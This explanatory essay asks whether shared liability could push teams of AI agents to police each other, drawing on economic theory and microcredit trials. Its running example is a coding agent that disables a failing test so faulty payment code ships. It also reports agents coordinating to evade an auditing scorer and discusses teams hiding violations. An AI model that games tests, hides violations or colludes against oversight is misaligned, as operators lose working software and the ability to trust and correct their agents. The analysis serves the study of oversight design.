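# Can shared liability make AI agents police each other?

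## What does it mean to hold AI agents jointly liable?

Under shared liability, which economists usually call "joint liability," every member of a group is penalized when any member breaks the law or a rule set by someone in charge. The practice is ancient and still common. In *Is the group responsible for the individual's crime?*, Liptak mentions a school class that lost the right to eat off school grounds because one student got into trouble, and a grandmother who lost her place in public housing because her grandson sold drugs from their apartment. In both cases, people were punished for what someone else did, on the theory that they could have prevented it.

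The same rule could apply to AI agents. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The operator runs the agent for its own purposes, and the developer made the model inside it. Operators often run agents in teams, which makes attribution (working out which member caused a violation) difficult. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "problem of many hands" and calls for clear rules on who answers for harm caused by agents' collective actions. One possible rule is to make the agents answer for each other.

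### Who pays under which rule

Under individual liability, only the member who committed the violation is penalized. *Strike one hundred to educate one* (Chapkovski, 2021) compared this with shared liability in a laboratory game with human players. Each player in a group of three received 20 tokens a round to keep or invest in a joint project. With a probability of one third, a computer then checked whether everyone had invested at least 11. Under individual liability, a player who fell short lost 7 tokens, while under shared liability the whole group lost earnings if even one player fell short.

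Joint and several liability differs from a shared penalty. It lets a victim collect the full damages from any one of the liable parties. If three firms are jointly and severally liable for $90,000 of damage, the victim can collect all of it from the richest firm, which can then recover shares from the other two. The victim gets no more than $90,000 in total. A shared penalty need not have this limit. An authority that fines each of three members $90,000 collects $270,000, and no member's payment reduces what the others owe.

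### Five coding agents and a disabled test

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives some reasons to run several agents instead of one: parts of a job may have to happen separately and at the same time, the whole job may be too complex for a single agent, and a second agent may succeed where the first fails. Often one agent, the orchestrator, splits up the work and hands the pieces to the others. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, an orchestrator producing a financial report sends one agent to find news and company filings, a second to pull the revenue and income figures out of them, and a third to run code that looks for trends, and then it writes up the result. The agents pass requests and results to each other as messages, for which common standards such as the Agent2Agent protocol now exist. An agent can also check another's output by reading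 or running it, and can send it back with objections or refuse to build on it. *Norms at a Price* (2026), a paper on the limits of training models to follow norms, describes monitoring in such systems as something agents do to other agents.

Suppose five coding agents build an online shop together, and one of them writes the payment code. That code fails one of the program's tests, which are small pieces of code that check whether the rest does what it should. The payment agent disables the test instead of fixing its code. Every remaining test passes, and the faulty code goes into the shop. The operator's rule is to penalise all five agents if it finds a disabled test.

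With individual liability, the other four would have nothing at stake. They might even gain, since the program now passes and the job is done. The shared penalty is meant to give each of them a reason to look at the payment code and restore the test. This is called mutual monitoring, where members of a group check each other's conduct and prevent, correct or report violations.

Shared liability differs from making a boss answer for subordinates. An employer is liable for what an employee does at work because the employer hires, instructs and can dismiss that employee. An operator could copy this by penalising only the orchestrator. Shared liability makes agents answer for each other even if none has authority over the others. This difference may affect how well a sanction works. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure around agents, points out that an agent's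 disapproval may affect an orchestrator differently than a short-lived subagent or a peer from another organisation.

Shared liability also differs from a team bonus, because the penalty depends on a violation and the bonus depends on the result. Economists have written extensively about group incentives as a cure for shirking when nobody can observe individual effort. Miceli and Segerson (2004), in *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty*, note that such models treat every worker as a potential shirker, whereas their own concerns a single offender who hides in a group of innocents. In the coding team, the difference is even greater because the bonus and the penalty conflict. Suppose the operator pays a bonus when the program passes all its tests. The disabled test then earns all five agents the bonus, and a colleague who restores the test loses the whole team its bonus. An operator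 that uses both incentives has to make the penalty outweigh the bonus.

### Levinson's argument

The best-known modern case for penalising groups in this way comes from Daryl Levinson, an American law professor, who published an overview of collective sanctions in 2003. He argues that even if the other members are innocent, they are "in an advantageous position to identify, monitor, and control responsible individuals" (a passage that both Liptak and Chapkovski quote), and the threat of a penalty can get them to use that position. An outside authority would need a lot of resources to learn what a neighbour or workmate already knows, so it leaves the job of finding the culprit to them.

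Chapkovski separates this from another defence of collective sanctions, which says that the other members were negligent: they could have stopped the wrongdoer and did nothing. The negligence defence is about blame. It has trouble with the member who had no idea what was going on, while Levinson's argument covers that member too, provided that a penalty would have made it worth finding out. For AI agents this is convenient, because an operator can adopt Levinson's reasoning without first settling whether a program can be blamed for anything. (Levinson does doubt that the people who bear such penalties are always "truly innocent", and the moral objection to punishing those who are is a serious one where people foot the bill.)

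The instrumental reading is older than modern law and economics. *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens* (Lanni, 2017) argues that the Athenians understood their collective sanctions mainly as a deterrent, not as an expression of inherited guilt.

A shared penalty can also deter because a would-be offender who cares about the others may hold back to spare them. This second mechanism is easily confused with Levinson's. It requires no monitoring, but it works only if the payment agent gives weight to penalties that fall on other agents. An operator would have to establish that a given model does this before relying on the effect.

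It is unclear whether people respond as Levinson's argument predicts. Collective sanctions were ineffective overall in Chapkovski's game, but the game left out part of his argument. The computer could detect exactly who had fallen short without effort, so the authority had no use for the players' better knowledge of each other. *Are Collective Punishment Policies Doomed to Backfire?* (2025) challenges the idea that collective punishment motivates people to police each other. Drawing on cases that include Western sanctions on Russia, it argues that pressure on the innocent members of a group tends to strengthen their shared identity, so they close ranks instead of turning on the guilty. That kind of identity belongs to human groups, and we can't assume that five copies of a coding model would share it. But the general worry still applies to AI agents, because a penalty gives them a motive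 to avoid it, and policing each other is only one way to do that.

### Five links

For the shared penalty to turn the other four coding agents into monitors, five things have to hold.

1. *Members can see the violation.* The other agents need access to the payment code, and they have to notice among all the changes that one test no longer runs. *Norms at a Price* argues that mutual observation thins out as populations of agents grow, which makes a team of five a favourable case. Ordinary security advice works against this link, however. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that each agent get only the data and tools that its role requires. That limits the damage a hijacked agent can do, but an agent that cannot open the payment code cannot police it either.

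2. *Members can stop it.* Somebody has to be able to restore the test, block the code or reach the operator. Complaining to the payment agent may not be enough: according to *Law at the Speed of AI*, it is unknown whether one agent's disapproval changes another's later conduct.

3. *Members care about the penalty*, in the plain sense that the prospect of it changes what they do. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists what a penalty could consist of, such as negative reward for an agent that is still learning, or a lower score or restricted access for one that runs on a language model. A restriction can limit harm without deterring anybody. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, accepts this for agents that carry no memory from one task to the next, and treats sanctions on them as containment.

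4. *Members judge honestly.* A monitor that passes a real violation, or reports honest work as one, is worse than useless, since the operator acts on what it hears. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), a study of language-model agents that compete with each other, suggests giving a report against a direct rival a different weight from a report against a distant agent. Reports in that study were voluntary and sparse, so many violations may never have come up at all.

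5. *Members have no cheaper escape than preventing the violation.* Once the faulty code is in the shop, an agent that tells the operator brings the penalty down on itself along with the rest. Silence costs nothing unless the operator finds the test by other means. Leniency, a reduced penalty for a member who reports its own group, is the usual remedy.

The scheme produces monitors only if every link holds. A heavier penalty has no effect on an agent that cannot see the code, and it may make matters worse if the agent can hide the violation. None of the works on AI agents in this list tests a penalty on a whole team for one member's act, and each addresses only one link.

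Suppose, for illustration, that for any one colleague each of the five links in the chain holds four times in five, independently of the other links. Then all five hold 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 of the time, or about one case in three. The operator needs only one colleague to catch and correct the violation, though, and with four independent colleagues the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.67⁴ ≈ 0.80. So a team can monitor fairly well even if each member is a poor monitor. But the second calculation assumes that the colleagues succeed or fail independently. Agents in a team may be copies of a single model, and copies are likely to overlook the same things and give in to the same temptations. If all four succeed or fail together, the chance stays at about one in three. It falls further if the agents free-ride, each leaving the checking to the others.

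### What can go wrong between agents

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by whether the agents have the same objectives and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same objective but fail to act together. The report's own experiment used two versions of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. One was trained on American driving conventions, where drivers move right to let emergency vehicles pass, and the other on Indian conventions, where they move left. The mixed pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Better models will presumably make fewer such mistakes. In the coding team, miscoordination would occur if two agents each assumed the other had reviewed the payment code.

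The report defines conflict broadly, as any outcome among agents with partly different objectives where at least one could have done better without any of the others doing worse. Free-riding on checks can lead to conflict in this sense, even without hostility. For example, all five agents might leave the payment code unread to save themselves a little work, then receive a penalty that a quick check would have avoided.

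Collusion is unwanted cooperation, typically secret and at someone else's expense. For example, margins at German petrol stations rose by 28 per cent in places with two competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. *Norms at a Price* describes a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators found roughly 1,200 language-model agents coordinating through a message board they had improvised, partly to evade the scorer they expected to audit them. The incident is evidence that agents can organise against oversight, but it doesn't show how they respond to a shared penalty.

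A shared penalty addresses the first of the two questions. It gives agents with partly different objectives one large objective in common, which should reduce conflict. But Hammond and colleagues also count it as collusion when agents' interests fit together and their cooperation is still undesirable. The five coding agents now share an interest in the operator never finding a disabled test, and they can serve that interest equally well by repairing the program or by hiding the disabled test.

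## When is it worth an agent's while to watch its colleagues?

A coding agent that reads a colleague's code uses time and computation on work that isn't its own. Under shared liability, it benefits only if the colleague has committed a violation, the check stops it, and the operator would otherwise have caught it. Let v be the chance of a violation, q the chance that the check stops it, p the chance that the operator would otherwise have caught it, L the penalty the checking agent would face, and c the time and computation the check takes, expressed in the same units as L.

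An agent that doesn't check expects to lose v × p × L. If it checks, the violation survives only with probability 1 − q, so it expects to lose v × (1 − q) × p × L, plus the cost c. Checking therefore pays when

v × q × p × L > c

If v = 0.05, q = 0.8, p = 0.5 and L = 100, the expected penalty is 2.5 without the check and 0.5 with it, so the check is worth 2. The agent should read the payment code only if that costs less than 2. Under individual liability, L is zero, so no check is worth making.

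The factor most easily forgotten is p. Levinson's argument spares the operator the job of finding the culprit, but the operator still has to find the violation. If it discovers only one disabled test in twenty, the same check is worth 0.2. (This is also why hiding a violation can tempt a group: it lowers p.)

A team bonus for passing all the tests also reduces the incentive to check. If the bonus is worth g to each member, and they keep it even if the operator later finds the disabled test, checking is worthwhile only when v × q × (p × L − g) > c. In the example, p × L is 50, so a bonus of 50 removes all reason to check, even though the penalty L is twice as large.

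There is also a limit to how far this motive can reduce violations. If agents commit fewer violations because colleagues are watching, v falls, and so does the value of watching. With c = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, a check is worthwhile only while v is above 0.025, so agents that count only penalties will stop checking once violations are rarer than one in forty.

### Stiglitz's cosigner

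Economists developed much of this theory to explain village lending. The Grameen Bank in Bangladesh made loans averaging about 70 dollars to members of self-chosen groups of about five, and other members could get no credit until the group had repaid its existing loans. Stiglitz (1990), in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, asked whether such an arrangement can leave borrowers better off even though each is liable for the others' defaults.

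Every borrower in his model chooses between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project succeeds more often and has the higher average return, so anyone investing their own money would choose it. The risky project pays more when it succeeds. A project that fails yields nothing, and the borrower repays nothing. The bank can't see which project the borrower has chosen.

To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose the bank lends 100 and wants 100 back on average. The safe project returns 150 with probability 0.9, and the risky one returns 175 with probability 0.6. If everyone chooses the safe project, the bank breaks even by charging 111.1 to those who succeed. At that price, the safe project leaves the borrower 0.9 × (150 − 111.1) = 35 on average, and the risky one leaves 0.6 × (175 − 111.1) = 38.3. The borrower therefore takes the risky project, and the bank gets back only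 about 67 on average.

A higher interest rate makes this worse, because borrowers with risky projects fail more often and so pay the interest less often. Larger loans also favour the risky project, which has larger fixed costs in Stiglitz's model. The bank therefore lends only as much as it can without making borrowers prefer the risky project. Borrowers would like to borrow more at the going rate, but they can't credibly promise to choose the safe project.

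If each borrower cosigns a neighbour's loan, a borrower who succeeds pays the bank 20 when the neighbour fails. Among safe borrowers this happens in 9 per cent of cases, which brings in 1.8 per loan on average, so a competitive bank can lower the repayment to 109.1. If both neighbours choose the safe project, each still gets 35 on average. If both choose the risky one, each gets 0.6 × (175 − 109.1) = 39.5, minus an average of 4.8 in payments for the other, which leaves 34.7. The safe project is now the better choice, and the bank can lend the full 100.

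Cosigning makes a borrower's income riskier. Without it, a successful borrower kept 38.9 for certain. With it, the same borrower keeps 40.9 if the neighbour succeeds and 20.9 if the neighbour fails. The average is unchanged, but a poor farmer will mind the spread far more than a bank with thousands of loans. Stiglitz proves that cosigning is still worthwhile when the cosigner's payment is small, because the lower interest rate almost exactly compensates for the added risk and the larger loan leaves the borrower better off. The proof covers only small payments, so it doesn't support making people liable for all of each other's debts.

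Stiglitz's assumptions favor peer monitoring. There are only two borrowers, and they can watch each other without effort because they live next door, so c is zero in the checking condition. An agent has to do some work to read a colleague's code, though checking a small change may take little.

The neighbours don't inform on each other in this model either. Stiglitz assumes that they decide together and agree not to report it if they both choose the risky project. Cosigning works because it changes what the pair wants.

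The penalty also follows a bad result, which may be due to bad luck, so even safe neighbours are sometimes penalised for each other's failures. An operator can spare its agents this part of the risk by penalising disabled tests instead of unsuccessful programs.

### Help, threats and sanctions

A colleague can lower the cost of the desired act by helping, or raise the cost of the alternative by threatening. Varian (1989), in *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents*, finds that the principal, meaning whoever sets the incentives, prefers a monitor who helps to one who threatens when each changes the relevant cost by a dollar. Both make the desired act relatively more attractive, but help also makes the job itself more attractive, so the principal can pay less to fill it.

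That extra advantage may not carry over to AI. If an agent can't turn down a job, the principal doesn't need to make the job attractive. In Varian's equations, a dollar of help is then worth exactly as much as a dollar of threat. There may still be practical reasons to prefer a colleague that repairs the payment code.

Varian also looks at agents who insure each other. If they can share the gains and losses that the principal uses as incentives, the insurance weakens those incentives and leaves the principal worse off. A penalty charged equally to every member has an advantage here, because they all lose at once and nobody in the group is left to compensate the others.

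In Stiglitz's model, borrowers default because they cannot pay. Besley and Coate (1995), in *Group lending, repayment incentives and social collateral*, study borrowers who can pay but may prefer not to. Arnold, Reeder and Steger (2009), in *Microfinance and markets*, set out the game, in which two borrowers owe a joint debt and the bank penalises both if it isn't paid in full. Each borrower's penalty rises with the return on their project, so one may have more to lose than the other.

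Suppose Anwar and Bina owe 10 each, and default would cost Anwar 8 and Bina 15. With separate loans, Bina pays and Anwar doesn't. With a joint loan, Bina would have to pay 20 to avoid a penalty of 15, so she defaults too, and the bank loses her repayment. If default would cost Bina 25 instead, she pays both debts, and the bank gains a repayment. Besley and Coate find that, when returns are spread evenly over a range and penalties are proportional to those returns, joint liability raises the repayment rate at low interest rates and reduces it at high ones.

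Social sanctions can make Anwar repay. If his neighbours can impose a further loss of 5 on him for refusing, he would lose 13 in total, so he prefers to pay his 10. Bina then pays hers as well. Besley and Coate show that with severe enough sanctions, joint liability always gives a higher repayment rate than individual liability. The scheme therefore depends on members being able to hurt each other outside the contract, an ability the lender doesn't supply.

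Even so, a high repayment rate doesn't mean borrowers like group loans. Arnold and colleagues show that a lender may be able to offer a group loan with a lower interest rate and a higher repayment rate, and still find that no borrower wants it.

Bina's problem can arise among coding agents too. Suppose the operator imposes a single penalty of L on every member if it finds any violations, however many there are. An agent then gains nothing by keeping the rules when a colleague's violation triggers the penalty anyway. With four colleagues who each commit a violation 5 per cent of the time, and an operator that catches half of all violations, this happens in about 10 per cent of cases, which is a tolerable loss of deterrence. If the colleagues commit violations half the time, it happens in 68 per cent of cases. A single shared penalty therefore deters less in teams where violations are more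 common, unless the operator penalises each violation separately.

### Choosing whom to answer for

Shared liability can also help before work begins, through the choice of partners. In another of Varian's models, a bank can interview applicants to tell good borrowers from bad ones, who will never repay, but an interview costs more than the bank earns on one loan. So it asks applicants to form groups, interviews one member of each, and accepts or rejects the whole group on the result. If a good loan earns 0.5 and an interview costs 3, a group of seven good borrowers earns 3.5, which covers the interview. An operator could similarly inspect one agent's work and accept or reject the team's entire output on the result.

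Shared liability fails to keep out bad borrowers if they can bribe their way into a group. Someone who never intends to repay can offer to split the entire loan among the other members. Varian calculates that they refuse only if their own projects return more than 2 for every 1 borrowed. Making the loans one after another helps, because a default then shuts out the members still waiting for theirs. For four members considering a fifth, this lowers the threshold to about 1.33.

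Ghatak (2000), in *Screening by the Company You Keep*, reaches a more favourable result for borrowers who are merely risky. Suppose safe borrowers succeed with probability 0.9 and risky ones with 0.6, and a successful borrower pays 20 if the partner fails. Everyone would prefer a safe partner. On average, having a safe partner instead of a risky one saves a risky borrower 0.6 × 0.3 × 20 = 3.6, but a safe borrower who accepts a risky partner loses 0.9 × 0.3 × 20 = 5.4. The risky borrower would not pay enough to compensate the safe one, so safe borrowers pair with each other and risky borrowers are left to do the same.

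The two losses differ because a borrower pays for a partner's failure only if the borrower has succeeded, and safe borrowers succeed more often. This reasoning doesn't apply to Varian's fraudster, who pays the bribe with money that was never going back to the bank.

The bank can use this sorting to tell safe borrowers from risky ones. It offers one contract with a low interest rate and a large payment if a partner fails, and another with a high rate and a small payment. Safe borrowers have safe partners and seldom make the extra payment, so they choose the low rate. Risky borrowers choose the other contract. Ghatak's result requires that borrowers know each other's risks and that successful projects earn enough to cover both the borrower's own repayment and the extra payment. Otherwise, the bank may need a subsidy.

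If better borrowers sort themselves into groups, repayment can improve without anyone monitoring anyone, so better repayment figures are not necessarily proof of mutual monitoring. Because Ghatak's result depends on this sorting, it is less useful to an operator that assembles its own team. Five copies of one model doing the same kind of task differ too little for sorting to matter much, and they can't sort themselves at all if they don't choose their colleagues. Sorting is more plausible where agents from different companies choose whom to work with.

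### Why more colleagues may not mean more checking

So far each agent has decided whether to check as if no other agent could. Now suppose that n agents could check the payment code, one check is enough, and that check is worth B to each of them, as it was worth 2 in the first example. If c is less than B, every agent wants the check to happen but would prefer another agent to do it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

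If the agents are alike and can't coordinate, the natural outcome is that each checks with the same probability. That probability has to leave each one indifferent between checking and not checking; otherwise all would check or none would. An agent that checks gets B − c for certain. An agent that doesn't check gets B unless all n − 1 others have also left it. If s is the chance that any one agent leaves it, then

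B − c = B × (1 − s^(n−1)), and so s^(n−1) = c/B

The chance that all n agents leave it is s^n, which equals (c/B)^(n/(n−1)).

The table below uses a check that costs 0.2 and a penalty of 100, so that c/B is 0.1 when every agent pays in full. In its last two columns, the operator charges the possible checkers one fixed penalty of 200 between them, so that two agents pay 100 each, five pay 40 and ten pay 20. (The offender's own penalty is separate.)

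| Possible checkers | Full penalty: each checks | Full penalty: nobody checks | Split penalty: each checks | Split penalty: nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% | 7% | 46% |

With the full penalty, ten agents leave the code unread almost eight times as often as two. However many agents join, though, the chance that nobody checks stays below c/B, which is 10 per cent here. The expected number of checks rises only from 1.8 with two agents to 2.3 with ten. For the payment agent's four colleagues, the chance that nobody checks is 4.6 per cent.

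This hurts the operator, who is left with the faulty code, but not the agents. Each agent can secure B − c by checking, and in equilibrium each expects exactly that, whatever the size of the team.

Splitting the penalty does much more harm, because each new member reduces the others' stake as well as giving them someone to leave the checking to. With twenty agents, each would pay 10, so a check would be worth exactly what it costs and nobody would have a reason to make one. Stiglitz names both problems when he explains why Grameen kept its groups small. In a large group, each member would like the others to do the monitoring and to "incur the ill will that would result from reporting offenders", and one member's default costs each of the others too little to bother about.

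In law, joint and several liability caps the total paid, so it works like the split penalty if the parties share the bill afterwards. Charging every member the full penalty preserves the incentive to monitor, but honest members then bear more risk with each colleague who joins.

The operator can easily remedy this kind of free-riding by naming one agent as the reviewer of the payment code. That agent can no longer count on the others, so it checks whenever its own condition holds. It would also help if agents decided in turn and could see whether an earlier one had checked. If none had, the last agent would know that the job had fallen to it. The calculation applies to a team with neither arrangement.

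It also depends on the assumption that one check is enough. With q = 0.8, a first check is worth 2 but misses one violation in five. If a second agent's mistakes are independent of the first's, its check is worth 0.4, which is still more than the cost of 0.2. A third such check is worth only 0.08, less than its cost. If the agents are copies that overlook the same faults, even the second check is worth nothing. So varied teams should suffer somewhat less from free-riding than uniform ones.

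### Holmström's teams

Splitting can weaken the incentive to work as well as the incentive to monitor. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) proved that if team members divide their output among themselves and nobody can tell who contributed what, no way of dividing it gives every member the full incentive to work.

Border's lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) give the proof in detail. At the efficient level of effort, a member's last dollar's worth of effort adds a dollar to output. Suppose a member skips that effort. To deter this, the member's pay must fall by at least a dollar, and since nobody knows who slacked, everyone's pay must fall by that much. In a team of five, the cuts would total at least five dollars, but a team that divides everything it produces has only one dollar less to share out. Under an equal division, each member loses only 20 cents, so the member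 who saved a dollar's worth of effort is better off.

The solution is to stop dividing all of the output among the members. Suppose five members together produce 100 if each makes an effort that costs 10. Each receives 15 if the output reaches 100, and nothing if it falls short. If the others work, a member who slacks saves 10 but loses 15, so each member works too. This is a group penalty, because all five lose their pay if one of them slacks. Somebody outside the team has to keep what the members lose, and Holmstrom saw this as a new role for the principal. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Bengt Holmstrom and the Black Box of the Firm* points out that the solution needs no monitoring, since the owners can simply collect what is left.

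Holmstrom's argument is quite different from Levinson's. Under Holmstrom's penalty, members control their own conduct and don't need to watch each other. If the payment agent responds to penalties, a large enough one can keep it from disabling the test even if none of its colleagues can see what it does. Individual liability would do the same if the operator could tell who was responsible, so Holmstrom's penalty is useful when the operator can't.

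The solution has two weaknesses. First, if one member slacks, the others' work no longer earns them anything, so everyone slacking is also a stable outcome. Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024) name such multiple outcomes, along with free-riding, as a general problem of collective pay in their survey of the field, *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* Second, the principal would profit from persuading a member to slack. When all five work, it pays out 75 and keeps 25, but if one slacks and the output falls to 80, it pays nothing and keeps 80.

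Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, shows that Holmstrom's group penalty doesn't generally achieve full effort when members dislike risk. He also examines a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when the result is poor. The spared member receives what the others lose, so no outsider has to keep the penalties. This contract works in a wider range of conditions than any other that divides the whole output. Human workers probably wouldn't accept it, but it might meet less resistance in a team of AI agents.

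Monitoring becomes worthwhile when the same people work together repeatedly. In *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives*, Arya, Fellingham and Glover (1997) find that a group measure of performance can be best even when the principal has a separate measure for each manager, because it gives each manager a reason to watch the others and a means of punishing them. Fleckinger and colleagues conclude that collective pay becomes cheaper for the principal when agents can observe each other's efforts and will keep working together. An AI agent that starts every task with no memory of the previous one has no continuing relationship to protect.

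### How large should a team of AI agents be?

The theory so far favours small groups. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, add that small teams can have more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the principal sees only the joint output. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, applies this type of theory to AI in a mathematical model, without testing actual agents. The model covers how agents respond to incentives, which is one link in the argument for shared liability, but it does not include mutual monitoring.

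In Ray's model, an operator chooses the number of agents and their pay. The agents are identical, and each decides how many resources to spend on the job. The operator sees one noisy measure of the agents' combined output. Each agent gets a fixed amount plus a bonus b for every unit on that measure. The noise grows faster than the team does, and the agents dislike variation in their pay, so the operator has to compensate them for that variation.

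For a team of n agents, the best bonus is

b = w / (1 + r × k × σ² × G(n))

where w is the value of a unit of output, r the agents' dislike of risk, k a measure of how costly effort is, and σ² × G(n) the noise in the measure. More noise calls for a weaker bonus. But the operator can also reduce the noise by running fewer agents, and Ray finds that this is where most of the adjustment should come.

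Suppose G(n) is n² and r × k × σ² is 0.01. The best team then has ten agents, each with a bonus of half of w. If the underlying noise σ² quadruples and the operator keeps all ten, the best bonus drops to a fifth of w. If the operator can choose the team size again, it cuts the team to five agents and keeps the bonus at half of w. The bonus stays exactly constant only when G is a power of n, as it is here. For other forms of G, the bonus changes, but less than it would in a team of fixed size.

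Ray then adds a supervising agent that spends resources to make the measure more precise. Its pay depends on the same measure, so it reduces the noise out of self-interest, and all the workers benefit. A better supervisor justifies a larger team, and the best supervisors should be matched with the best workers. The operator gains most from a supervisor when the noise is moderate. When there is very little noise, an automatic measure is enough, and when there is a lot, motivating the supervisor costs too much.

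How far this applies to language-model agents depends mainly on whether they dislike risk, as the model assumes. Ray defends the assumption by arguing that a very low payoff could exhaust an agent's budget and shut it down. That fits an agent with its own account better than a coding agent whose operator pays all the bills. If agents don't dislike risk, noise does them no harm in this model and the best team size has no limit.

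In the team of ten, each extra unit of output earns the operator w, but the operator pays each agent a bonus of w/2 for it, or 5w in total. Like Holmstrom's group penalty, these bonuses give every agent a stake in the same unit without dividing it. The operator breaks even by making the fixed part of the agents' pay negative. The agents then in effect pay to take part, which an agent with no assets of its own can't do.

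## What happened when people were made jointly liable?

The best field evidence on shared liability comes from microcredit, where lenders have added or removed it while still lending to the same kind of people. The violation in these studies is a missed repayment, which is only loosely comparable to breaking a rule, since some borrowers miss payments because their business failed. But most of the studies compare shared and individual liability directly.

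### The Philippines: taking liability away

On the island of Leyte, the Green Bank of Caraga lent to women with small businesses, starting with loans of roughly $18 to $90. The borrowers met every week at a lending centre and paid their instalments in front of each other. They formed groups of five within the centre. If one woman couldn't pay, the other four had to cover her missed payments, and if they couldn't, the whole centre had to.

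In *Group versus individual liability*, Giné and Karlan (2014) had the bank drop this rule in 80 of its 169 centres, chosen at random. The bank kept the weekly meetings, the interest rate and the prospect of a larger loan after good repayment. Researchers often saw groups clap when they heard the news. These borrowers had already chosen their groups under the old rule, so any change in repayment would have to come from changes in monitoring and pressure, not from the choice of partners.

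Repayment didn't measurably worsen when the bank dropped shared liability. On the due date, an average of about 0.2 per cent of a loan was overdue, and the switch changed this by an estimated −0.1 percentage points, give or take 0.2. The result was the same for loans that the bank had made before the switch and collected afterwards. The effect on the number of late payers is less certain. About 4.5 per cent of loans had something overdue on the due date, and the estimated increase was 0.8 points, give or take about 2.4. So the trial rules out a large loss to the bank, but not a moderate increase in the number of women who paid late.

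But monitoring declined. More than a year after the first switches, the researchers asked clients how many payments each of the other members had missed in the past three months, and whether she would miss any in the next three. Clients in the switched centres were less accurate about past missed payments, and the newer clients were also worse at predicting future ones. Clients who shared liability may have learned about some missed payments simply because they had to chip in when somebody fell short. Still, the pattern fits Levinson's argument that a shared penalty makes people pay attention to each other, although the bank didn't need that attention to get its money back.

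Centres with individual liability also gained 0.84 more new clients per quarter, compared with an average of 2.5, and were 13.7 percentage points less likely to close. Existing members knew the newcomers better than under joint liability. Giné and Karlan suggest that people had been reluctant to invite friends and relatives whom they might later have to punish. The average loan shrank, though, so the bank's total lending didn't increase.

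In a second trial, as the bank expanded into new areas, the researchers randomly assigned 124 villages to shared liability, individual liability, or shared liability for the first loan only. Repayment again did not differ significantly among the three. This result is harder to interpret because the bank opened centres in only 68 of the villages: 27 of the 43 with shared liability, 23 of the 41 with individual liability, and 18 of the 40 with shared liability for the first loan only. In some places, loan officers reportedly disliked lending without guarantors. If they avoided riskier villages when they had no guarantors, individual liability would look safer than it was.

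The women on Leyte may have kept paying because they still paid in public every week, so a defaulter risked her reputation among people who might otherwise lend to her privately. In line with this, default rose after the switch among women with weak ties to the rest of their centre, relative to similar women who remained under shared liability. The bank's staff may also have taken over some of the pressure that members had put on each other. Former clients of the switched centres were less likely to have been forced out by other members and more likely to have been forced out by a loan officer. Officers didn't spend measurably more time on these centres overall. In the new areas, however, they spent about 90 minutes more per week collecting repayments at each centre with individual liability; the average across all centres was 108 minutes.

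### India: adding it

In November 2007, Saath, a non-profit lender in Ahmedabad, India, stopped making individual loans and began lending only to groups of three to six borrowers, who mostly chose each other. Borrowers with an individual loan kept it until they had paid it off, so they moved to group loans at different times of the year. In *Liability Structure in Small-Scale Finance*, Carpena, Cole and colleagues (2012) used this to compare borrowers who had already moved with those who had not. They followed 276 people who took out both kinds of loan, so they could also compare each person with their own earlier record.

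Borrowers had missed almost 20 per cent of the monthly payments on their individual loans, but they missed 0.1 per cent on group loans. After allowing for differences between people and between months, Carpena and colleagues estimated that group loans reduced the share of missed payments by 11.2 percentage points. Borrowers also became about 20 percentage points less likely to miss the monthly savings deposit that Saath required.

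That is a big effect, but several other things changed at the same time. The average loan grew from about 10,000 to 18,000 rupees, the interest rate rose from 18 to 24 per cent, and instalments that used to shrink over time became equal. Carpena and colleagues argue that the higher interest and larger late instalments should have made repayment harder, so the true effect may be even larger. A bigger loan, however, could have improved repayment by making the relationship with Saath more valuable. They checked for this by comparing borrowers whose loans had grown by different amounts, and found no systematic pattern.

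Saath also changed how it collected payments. An officer used to visit every borrower at home, but with group loans the officer usually visited only a leader, who had collected from the others. If anyone fell short, the officer called the group together and took the missing instalment from the other members. The repayment figures count what reached Saath, so if another member covered a missed instalment before the officer arrived, the payment would presumably have looked like any other. Better repayment may therefore mean that borrowers became more reliable, that other members paid for them, or both.

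The old rule was also weak. Individual borrowers needed two guarantors with savings at Saath, but Saath never seized a borrower's or guarantor's savings. So the study compares individual liability that Saath hardly enforced with shared liability that its officers enforced every month.

Almost 80 per cent of borrowers who finished an individual loan and could have taken a group loan didn't take one, and Carpena and colleagues don't know why. Their estimate therefore applies only to people who were willing to be liable for each other's loans.

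### Mongolia: liability instead of collateral

*Group lending or individual lending?* (Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial with 1,148 poor women in 40 Mongolian villages. The researchers randomly assigned 15 villages to group loans, 15 to individual loans and 10 to neither. In the group-loan villages, XacBank would stop lending to everyone in a group if the group didn't repay in full. Neither scheme required borrowers to attend public meetings.

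Repayment did not differ significantly between XacBank's group and individual loans, even though individual borrowers put up more security. The bank took collateral for 91 per cent of individual loans, worth close to 90 per cent of the loan on average, while groups usually only had to save a fifth of what they wanted to borrow. This could count in favour of shared liability, which seems to have secured repayment about as well as much heavier security did. However, the group loans were also smaller, with a first loan averaging $279 compared with $411, and the bank checked every application itself in both schemes.

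Compared with the villages without loans, group loans increased the chance of owning a business by 10 per cent, and households ate more and better food. Individual loans had no such overall effects. Attanasio and colleagues suggest that group members kept each other from spending the loans on things other than a business. Over time, women with group loans gave less money to friends and relatives, which fits this explanation.

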